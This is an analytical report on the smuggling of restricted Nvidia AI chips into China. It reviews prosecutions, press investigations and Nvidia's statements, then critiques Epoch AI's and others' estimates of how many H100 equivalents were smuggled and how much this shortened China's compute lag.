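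In the third of the smaller American cases, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, a charge that does not require proof that any chips reached China. The servers, from Dell and Super Micro, went from Singapore to Malaysia. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said they probably contained Nvidia chips but that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

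Taiwan has since brought a case about newer chips. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers because of problems with their documents, and eight got through. In total, 74 servers allegedly reached China, so most must have gone in other shipments.

The article values the servers at $4 million to $5 million each. An ordinary eight-chip Blackwell server costs around a tenth of that, and even a 72-chip rack costs about $3 million. The 74 units hold 592 chips if they are eight-chip servers and 5,328 if they are racks.

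Both this case and the alleged order of more than 1,000 servers for Shao involve Japan. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for much of Southeast Asia, where the front companies in most earlier cases were based, but not for Japan. Smugglers who already have a buyer in Japan will therefore not need to change much.

### The market inside China

Sellers in China have often advertised restricted chips openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips online in 2024. That August, the New York Times reported from Shenzhen's electronics markets, where representatives of 11 companies said they sold or transported banned chips. One vendor described a $103 million shipment of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

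By 2025 the trade had moved on to Blackwell chips. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that traders were getting Blackwell servers through companies registered outside China. In July, the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. It based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. A server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $490,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States.

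That premium is small for contraband. It has to cover the front company, the extra freight, the broker's profit and the risk of losing a shipment. If American enforcement had been stopping most shipments at the time, Chinese buyers would probably have paid several times the normal price. But demand also affects the price, and some large Chinese companies were renting chips abroad instead of buying smuggled ones.

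In 2024 Reuters reviewed tender documents published by Chinese buyers and found that universities, state research institutes and military bodies had bought restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small batches. Reuters also reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's advanced chips, including one that handled up to 500 a month. There would not be that much repair work unless many thousands of these chips were in use, though some may have entered China before the controls.

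Breaking US export law is not in itself a crime in China. The United States applies its export controls to goods even after they leave the country, so someone in Shenzhen who resells a chip knowing that it was exported illegally can violate them. But Chinese police do not enforce those controls, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Lawyers told the Financial Times that companies in China could legally receive and sell restricted chips as long as someone had paid the import duties.

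The Shanghai rack shows how little some owners feel they need to hide. Stan reports that Shuoyao pledged Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan. A lender would be unlikely to accept chips it expected the police to seize. The loan is more than four times the usual price of one rack, so either other equipment backed it too or Blackwell hardware is worth much more in Shanghai.

Under Chinese law, bringing in goods without declaring them or paying duty is smuggling, whether or not the United States restricts their export. For years Chinese customs officers reportedly let restricted chips through if the importer paid the duty. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had begun checking shipments of Nvidia chips much more strictly, to push companies towards Chinese processors. Smugglers may therefore now have to hide the chips from both governments.

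### Nvidia's statements on diversion

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, at nearly two tons, was too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

There was already evidence against this. Singapore had charged three men in February, and American newspapers had been describing the resale market for nearly a year. The weight of a rack was not much of an obstacle either, since heavy goods routinely cross borders as freight. A 72-chip rack of the next Blackwell version was in Shanghai by the end of the following year.

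Huang took a different position in December 2026. In a nearly 12-hour closed session with House lawmakers on December 1, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied that his earlier statement "was not a lie", because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

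In that reply, he defends a narrower claim than the one he made in Taipei. He may have believed that Megaspeed was keeping its chips in Southeast Asia, but in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

Nvidia has a reasonable defence against blame for the leaks. It sells most of its chips to server makers, which sell the servers to distributors and cloud companies, which may resell them. Huang told the Senate that the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The Super Micro case supports him if the allegations are true, because an executive there deceived his own company's compliance staff, and Nvidia was one step further up the supply chain.

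Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He pointed out that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed and had developed software to help locate its chips. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the scheme, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

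In the new indictment, prosecutors allege that Shao and others bought servers for Megaspeed through other companies and sent them to China. They have not publicly alleged that the GPUs Megaspeed bought directly were also sent there, so the indictment does not quite contradict Huang's belief about Megaspeed either.

The defence is weaker on how carefully Nvidia checked the buyer. It approved a new company with little revenue and unclear owners, sold it a very large number of chips and stopped only after US investigators had asked for the records. Nvidia also profits from a sale whether or not the chips later go to China, so it has less reason than the government to investigate a good customer. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia did not provide service or support for those products. That is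 a fair argument about efficiency, but it does not show that nobody was building such data centres.

### The limits of court records and journalism

Court records are most useful as evidence of particular schemes. Hsu and Sun have admitted crimes, and people rarely do so without substantial evidence against them. The remaining allegations in these cases come from prosecutors, who choose the most striking messages and photographs. Liaw has not yet had the chance to answer the allegations at trial.

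Investigators have far fewer records of the chips once they are in China. American investigators can subpoena a Californian server maker and get footage from a Southeast Asian warehouse, but they cannot search a data centre in Shanghai. This is why the Super Micro charges describe the repacking and the dummy servers in detail but include little about who used the real ones. Prosecutors also tend to give dollar values instead of chip counts, because value is easier to prove from invoices. The same $510 million could represent about 8,000 Blackwell chips or 14,000 Hopper chips, and the Blackwells would have more total computing power.

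Cases also come to light late and unevenly. The $510 million of servers left in April and May 2025, prosecutors brought charges ten months later, and the link to Megaspeed became public nine months after that. We can therefore infer almost nothing about smuggling in late 2026 from a lack of cases about that period. The schemes that investigators find are probably more careless than average, such as those where somebody made a mistake in the Taiwanese paperwork or worked in front of a camera. An increase in prosecutions could come from more smuggling or only from more investigators.

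Journalists can find out more inside China, where they can talk to sellers, look at contracts and see the hardware. But sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Three brokers may advertise the same 100 servers, and a trader who claims to have hundreds of chips may only hope to find them after a customer pays a deposit. Import records are more reliable, but they only cover what a company bought.

The dummy servers allegedly fooled people standing next to them, so a visual inspection may not be enough. An inspector has to switch the machines on, or at least open them, which requires the owner's cooperation. Better evidence on the biggest case may come from Liaw's trial, where witnesses would have to testify under oath and defence lawyers could challenge the shipping records. The court has moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that may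 matter to Liaw's defence, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

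## How many chips have been smuggled

Prosecutors and reporters have found some of the smuggled chips. To estimate the total, researchers must either estimate how many those investigations missed or use a method that doesn't rely on the known cases.

Researchers can estimate how many chips have been smuggled by adding up the chips in known cases and dividing by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light. If investigators have found 100,000 chips and the detection rate is 25%, smugglers diverted 400,000. Researchers can also multiply the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Or they can compare trade records, since Chinese customs may list servers arriving from a country that has no record of sending them.

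All of these calculations need at least one number that nobody has measured. Researchers therefore choose a range for each uncertain number and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. The simulation in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, did this 200,000 times. Half of the results fall below the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the chosen ranges, so it can miss the true value if a range is wrong.

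Researchers can sometimes count other smuggled goods directly. For example, Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware, and researchers traced the Western chips inside it. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to expose smuggled AI chips, and that people who collect such data there risk punishment.

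### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

In 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent", and Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed that it came to hundreds or low thousands of chips. That was plausible then, because Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 until that autumn and had little reason to pay a smuggler. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald forecast a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

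By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, eleven times the earlier figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which buy in bulk from server makers or Nvidia and send some of the chips on to China. Grunewald and Fist estimated the volume on each route from press reports, weighted the routes by probability and combined them.

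A search of three Chinese websites also found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers of servers had about 1,200 GPUs each on average, and sellers of cards about 400. That makes roughly 98,000 GPUs in all, which is close to the model's 140,000 but is only weak support for it. The stock figures came from some of the sellers on just one site, and some of the listings were probably fake. The listings also show stock in December 2024, while the model estimates a year's sales. Sales for the year would be far higher than 98,000 if sellers sold and replaced their stock four times, and far lower if they were all advertising the same goods.

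ChinaTalk extended the count to the end of 2025. For 2024 it used Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips and treated each one as an H100. For 2025 it ran its own simulation, which gave 312,000 H100 equivalents, bringing the total for the two years to 452,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published at the end of April, gives the highest of the three estimates, about 660,000 H100e through 2025. The table uses the paper's conversions between chips and H100e and gives 90% intervals in brackets.

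| Period | Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk, with Grunewald and Fist for 2024 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
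| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The yearly medians do not quite add up to the totals, which is normal when a range has a long upper tail. The cause of this mismatch also affects Epoch AI's final figure.

The estimates differ in which chips were smuggled as well as how many. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were Hopper chips, while Grunewald and Fist assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, the average chip was worth 1.71 H100s in Epoch AI's estimate and 1.44 in ChinaTalk's. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and all the rest were Hoppers, those averages imply Blackwell shares of about 47% and 30%. The difference in chip mix accounts for about 76,000 of the 168,000 H100e gap between the two 2025 estimates, and Epoch AI's higher chip count accounts for the rest.

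Some evidence supports Epoch AI's higher figure for the Blackwell share. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the B200 was the restricted chip most in demand in China and the easiest to find. The Super Micro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025, and most of the chips that Megaspeed could not account for seem to have been Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's interval is probably too wide. Its lower end, 193,500, is the sum of the lower ends for 2024 and 2025, and its upper end is the sum of the upper ends. That would be correct only if the true figures for the two years were certain to be both low or both high. Its 2024 figure of 140,000 H100e also looks too high, since the mix of chips in its source, Grunewald and Fist, gives 103,000.

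The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, Epoch AI adapted part of their model, and all three relied on the same few newspaper investigations. One new case can also change an estimate considerably. After the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling in its model, and its median for 2025 rose 30% from 240,000.

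### Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one based on diversions and one on resales. Every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so complete counts of the two should roughly match.

The diversion estimate starts from Epoch AI's list of cases in 2024 and 2025, which is based on indictments and news reports and excludes attempts known to have failed. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

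| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| A broker called Mike | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | About 8,000 | About 8,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the H100e, so the ten smaller cases hardly affect the total. Doubling the H100e in each of the ten would add only about 30,000.

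The figure of 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case is itself an estimate, based on the $2.5 billion that the front company spent. It implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-chip server. At $300,000 to $500,000 per server, the same money would buy only 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The entries for Aperia and Li Ming, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million in Singapore's fraud case. Singapore could not say whether those servers left Malaysia, so some of the chips may never have reached China.

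Epoch AI allowed for such problems in two ways. It assumed that the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also gave individual cases their own ranges. In the Super Micro case, it assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, and in the Megaspeed case, that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did.

The Super Micro range is reasonable. The prosecutors' firm figure is only $510 million, but their indictment says that "most of the servers" went to China and that the front company could not have stored or used so many. The company was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) supports the prosecutors' account by pointing out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only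 a few hundred in total.

### From the allegations to a total

The simplest version of the calculation is:

total = alleged H100e × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

A starting figure of 282,000 H100e, with 80% accuracy and a 25% detection rate, gives a total of about 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion is 530,000, lower mostly because it makes allowances for individual cases. The midpoint of each allowance range leaves about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding about 30,000 from the smaller cases gives a starting figure of about 191,000 instead of 282,000.

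| Detection rate | Total from 282,000 H100e | Total from 191,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The remaining gap, between 610,000 and 530,000, is harder to explain from the published method. At a detection rate of 25%, a total of 530,000 implies a starting figure of about 166,000. If Super Micro and the smaller cases are counted as above, that leaves only 30,000 H100e for Megaspeed, about a quarter of the allegation. Epoch AI may have treated low values for Megaspeed as more likely than high ones, or discounted the smaller cases too.

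The detection rate accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, and lowering the detection rate alone from 80% to 10% raises the total from 190,000 to 1.53 million. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%, both with a median of about 25%. The choice of range has little effect on the median total, but it affects how low the total could be.

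Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. But its diversion estimate alone leaves about a one in five chance that the total is lower, assuming the usual lopsided (lognormal) distribution. The chance falls to about one in twenty only after Epoch AI adds the evidence from the market.

### Counting sellers in China

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, a range it took from Grunewald and Fist. The range covers the Wall Street Journal's count of more than 70 distributors and the New York Times's count of nearly 100 shops. Few reports from 2025 counted vendors, so Epoch AI widened the range for that year to between 20 and 200.

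Under Epoch AI's assumptions, each vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1,560, and 75 vendors selling that many would sell 117,000 chips a year in total. But a few vendors with very large sales raise the average well above the midpoint. If sales per vendor are lognormal, the average is about 2,700 and the total is about 200,000 a year.

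Which total is closer depends on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. If they all had a good or a bad year at the same time, one vendor's high sales wouldn't offset another's low sales, and the lower total would be the typical result. If their sales were unrelated, the large vendors would bring the total close to the higher figure almost every time. Epoch AI assumed a mixture of the two, which also keeps the range from being far too wide or far too narrow.

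Epoch AI raised its upper limit for April to July 2025, when the H20 ban gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. One vendor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion of sales the Financial Times reported for the whole market covered about 24,000 chips. At the same average price, Gate of the Era would have sold about 9,600 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year, which is close to the new upper limit of 40,000.

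Some users may arrange smuggling themselves, without using a vendor that journalists could find. Epoch AI assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, with a range of 57% to 96%, and raised its estimate to include the rest. Its final resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

These figures depend heavily on what sellers told reporters, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Vendors also sell to one another. If every chip passed through two of the vendors in the count, the resale median would fall by half, to 350,000. But the figures could also be too low, because reporters are more likely to meet small dealers than people who sell thousands of servers privately. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro hardware went to China within a few weeks. That is half of what the Financial Times found for the whole market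 in three months, so the newspaper's figure was probably too low.

The quarterly estimates deserve less weight than the annual ones. Epoch AI divided its 2024 estimate between quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia made one quarter earlier. The rise from about 29,000 H100e in the first quarter to 52,000 in the last therefore reflects Nvidia's production, and reporters did not observe such a rise in smuggling.

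### Why the average is higher

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion result. The diversion estimate had a median of 530,000, and the other had a median of 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000.

For example, suppose two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million chips, with equal probability. Averaging a result from one with a result from the other gives nine equally likely answers, whose median is 850,000, although each model's own median is 500,000. The median rises because a high result raises the average by much more than a low result reduces it.

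Averaging also narrows the range. The average is 200,000 only when both models produce 200,000, which happens one time in nine instead of one in three. The same is true of 1.5 million. Epoch AI's combined interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its lower end is above that of either estimate alone.

Averaging draws is an odd way to combine two estimates of the same number. If both distributions are lognormal and their errors are independent, the standard method is to average the estimates on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise one. This produces a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 275,000 to 1.3 million. The 660,000 figure is therefore perhaps 10% too high, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

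The more serious problem is that the evidence overlaps, because both methods can justify a narrower range only if it is independent. Five cases, including those of the brokers called Mike and William, appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. Some of the servers in the Financial Times investigation may also have come from the Super Micro scheme, since the newspaper often mentioned Super Micro products. If a report used in both estimates is wrong, it will bias both in the same direction.

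### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it argues are better comparisons than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a company diverting servers can find its earlier sales in its invoices, whereas police who seize a shipment of drugs may learn nothing about earlier ones.

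The comparison is reasonable but far from exact. A tax authority can audit people at random to learn how much evasion it normally misses, but no one has done the equivalent for chip exports. A tax authority can also demand records from the taxpayer, while American investigators cannot demand them from a buyer in Shenzhen.

A company that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers and has nowhere to put them is easier to notice than a student with six chips in a suitcase. If investigators are better at finding large schemes, and those schemes move most of the chips, investigators could be detecting a much larger share of smuggled chips than of smugglers. At a 25% detection rate for chips, about 460,000 H100e would have gone undetected. Smuggling that many would take more than three additional schemes as large as the whole alleged Super Micro purchase, or a very large number of small ones.

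Some recent evidence suggests that investigators had missed something very big. Two people who know Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, according to Grunewald. The shipments reportedly took about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. At the chip mixes Epoch AI assumed for 2024 and 2025, that would be between 230,000 and 410,000 H100e, which might be more than all the earlier listed cases combined. But the figure depends on two people's word, and nobody has said publicly how many of these chips are also among Megaspeed's own purchases.

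If the claim is true and most of the chips moved before 2026, a detection rate of 80% in April was much too high. It would still be a mistake to add the chips to the list and divide by 25% again. At that rate, and with 80% accuracy, every newly alleged chip adds 3.2 chips to the total. But a large discovery leaves fewer chips undiscovered, so researchers should raise the detection rate when they add it.

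Researchers could in principle get a better figure by sampling smuggled chips on the Chinese market. If they had the serial numbers of 1,000 chips from across the country and could trace 250 of them to known schemes, the detection rate would be about 25%, provided the sample was representative. Nvidia and the server makers have the sales records needed for this, but no outsider has had a suitable sample of chips from China.

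### Whether Epoch AI counted some chips twice

Epoch AI counted the Super Micro chips (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed chips (111,000 H100e) separately. Reports indicated that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, and Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed was not the front company in the Super Micro indictment. But the two counts may overlap, because the U.S. Department of Justice now says, in the December 2026 indictment, that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

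The same people could still have moved two different sets of chips. Epoch AI's Megaspeed figure comes from an audit. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, which left about 50,000 missing. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao bought Super Micro servers through other companies and sent them to China. If he did, those servers were probably not among Megaspeed's imports. Chips would be counted twice only if the same servers appeared in both OBON's purchases and Megaspeed's import records.

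There may therefore be no overlap. The order for more than 1,000 servers that Sun allegedly placed for Shao would be a moderate overlap. That many eight-chip servers hold about 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e if all are B200s. Removing them from the list would lower the result of the simple calculation by about 64,000. But Sun was to place that order through a Japanese company, so the $2.5 billion may not include those servers. In that case, the new indictment would raise the estimate.

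If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also counted in the Super Micro figure, the simple calculation would give about 550,000 instead of 900,000. With the allowances for individual cases, it would give about 430,000 instead of 610,000. The resale estimate would not change, because it does not use the list of diversions. Assuming the diversion-based estimate has about 60% of the weight, the combined median would drop from 660,000 to between 550,000 and 600,000.

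A bigger problem for the Megaspeed figure is that the chips may not have been missing. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia had counted every one. Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found on those visits. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the effect on the estimate is the same as if the overlap were complete, and the total would still be over half a million.

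The estimate is small only under much more sceptical assumptions. If Megaspeed smuggled nothing and only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China, the list shrinks to about 59,000 H100e, and a detection rate of 25% gives 190,000. That is possible, but only if prosecutors are wrong about where most of the servers went, and it would leave too few chips to supply the large market that reporters found in China.

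### Trade records and the figures for 2026

Trade statistics give a partly independent check. For a long time, smugglers had little reason to hide restricted chips from Chinese customs, so the chips can show up in China's import figures even when the exporter hid their destination.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro entry, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips. That is just over a fifth of Epoch AI's total of 466,000, a believable share for one country on the route. But trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips.

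*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written with colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, also uses trade data and comes closest to an estimate for 2026. It puts the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for the year. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Most of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The gap between Malaysia's and China's figures could therefore miss many smuggled servers made in Taiwan.

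The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues think many of the machines hold AI chips because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. Legal products do not fit that price well. In a server with eight of the graphics cards that ByteDance and others ordered in 2026, the cards would cost less than $100,000 in total. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s, worth perhaps $1.2 billion, had entered mainland China by November.

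At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. If all the chips were B200s, they would equal about 550,000 H100e, roughly 15% more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. The true figure could be much lower if many of the servers were ordinary ones. It could also be higher, because Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, warns that tallies from public documents "almost certainly understate" the volume.

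SemiAnalysis separately estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is about 1.2 million H100e if the chips are all Hoppers and roughly 2 million if they are all Blackwells, which do more computing for the same power. Adding 550,000 for 2026 to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.21 million, at the bottom of that range. Many of the smuggled chips are Blackwells, so the SemiAnalysis figure suggests a higher total. However, that figure could include chips that entered China before the United States restricted them, and SemiAnalysis shares much of the data behind it only with paying customers.

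## Where China's compute comes from and how much was smuggled

The effect of 660,000 smuggled H100e depends on how much computing power China got in other ways. According to Epoch AI, publicly alleged diversions total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.86 million.

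### The stock at the end of 2025

| Source | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20s | 220,000 |
| Huawei chips made in 2025 | 440,000 to 640,000 |
| Other legal and domestic chips | 340,000 to 540,000 |
| All legal and domestic chips | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Total | 1.86 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) |

Chips smuggled in breach of US rules make up an estimated 35% of China's AI compute. The low estimate is 19% and the high estimate is 57%.

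China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their launch in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025. That is about 1.5 million chips, but each counts as 0.15 of an H100. The "other" row is what remains of the 1.2 million after subtracting the H20s and Huawei's 2025 output. It should consist mostly of A100s bought before October 2022, A800s and H800s bought before late 2023, older Ascends, and chips from smaller Chinese companies.

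Huawei's contribution is harder to estimate. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If all of them were 910Cs, they would total 640,000 H100e. But Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* implies that only about 300,000 were 910Cs. The 910C combines two of the older 910Bs, so if the other 500,000 were 910Bs, the total would be 440,000 H100e.

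The 800,000 may be too high. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000. An analyst at the bank Mizuho expected 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on estimates like these. If the Commerce Department was right, the legal and domestic stock was only 720,000 to 920,000 H100e, and smuggled chips made up 42% to 48% of the total.

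Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which allows a rough check on the figure of 1.2 million H100e for legal and domestic chips. The smuggled 660,000 H100e would be about 3% of the world total, which implies a total of about 22 million. Five per cent of that is 1.1 million, close to the legal and domestic figure, so the 5% probably leaves out smuggled chips. The match is only mildly reassuring, because the two calculations share much of their data.

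Grunewald and Fist gave a much lower share in June 2025. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Their share is lower partly because they looked only at 2024, before smugglers had many Blackwells to sell. But if the 10% corresponds to their median of 103,000 smuggled H100e, China must have acquired about a million H100e in 2024 alone. That is hard to reconcile with a legal and domestic stock of 1.2 million a year later, so they must have counted more legal supply than Epoch AI does.

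### How much smuggling shortened the delay

Smuggling raised China's stock from 1.2 million to 1.86 million H100e, which cut the US compute advantage by a factor of 1.55. The lag formula turns this into time, and the size of the American stock cancels out:

change in lag = ln(1.55) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the leader's compute)

If US compute grows fourfold a year, smuggling shortens China's lag by 0.32 years, or about four months. With a US advantage of 10 to 1 after smuggling, China's lag would be 1.7 years, compared with 2.0 years without smuggling.

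| Smuggled H100e | Cut in US advantage | Months gained at 2.5× yearly growth | At 3.3× | At 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.24 times | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 660,000 | 1.55 times | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 1.6 million | 2.33 times | 11 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

The slower growth rates, Epoch AI's 2.5 and Stanford HAI's 3.3, fit whole countries better, so four to six months is a reasonable central estimate.

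These figures assume that Chinese buyers would have found nothing to replace the smuggled chips. Some would have rented more compute abroad, so the real effect is probably smaller. But the smuggled chips were also better than most of the legal ones, which makes the effect slightly larger. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications suggest 80%. Counting Huawei's 2025 chips at the lower rate adds at most two weeks to the four months.

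### What one developer can use

No single Chinese developer has 1.86 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The smuggled chips went to cloud companies, universities, state institutes and small firms, many of which had no plans to train a large model. Epoch AI compares the smuggled total to what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time, but xAI could use its chips for its own models.

Suppose a developer controls a tenth of China's stock, or 186,000 H100e, and uses a third of that for one training run while the rest serves users and runs experiments. At 40% utilisation, those 62,000 H100e could do about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The whole national stock could in theory do 30 times as much, but only if every owner in China gave up their chips and someone connected them. Both fractions are guesses. Epoch AI estimates individual developers'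 compute use for only five companies, all American.

The effect of smuggling on the lag is just as uneven, because only developers that bought smuggled chips gained time. A developer that doubled its cluster with them gained six months, assuming compute grows fourfold a year. National totals also leave out chips rented abroad, which matter most to the large companies that can afford them.

### What arrived in 2026

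The Substrate, an online publication, forecast that legal imports would supply about 60% of China's new training compute in 2026. The forecast was far off, at least for chips that reached the mainland.

| Source | H100e in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips | perhaps 550,000 |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China by November | 40,000 |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
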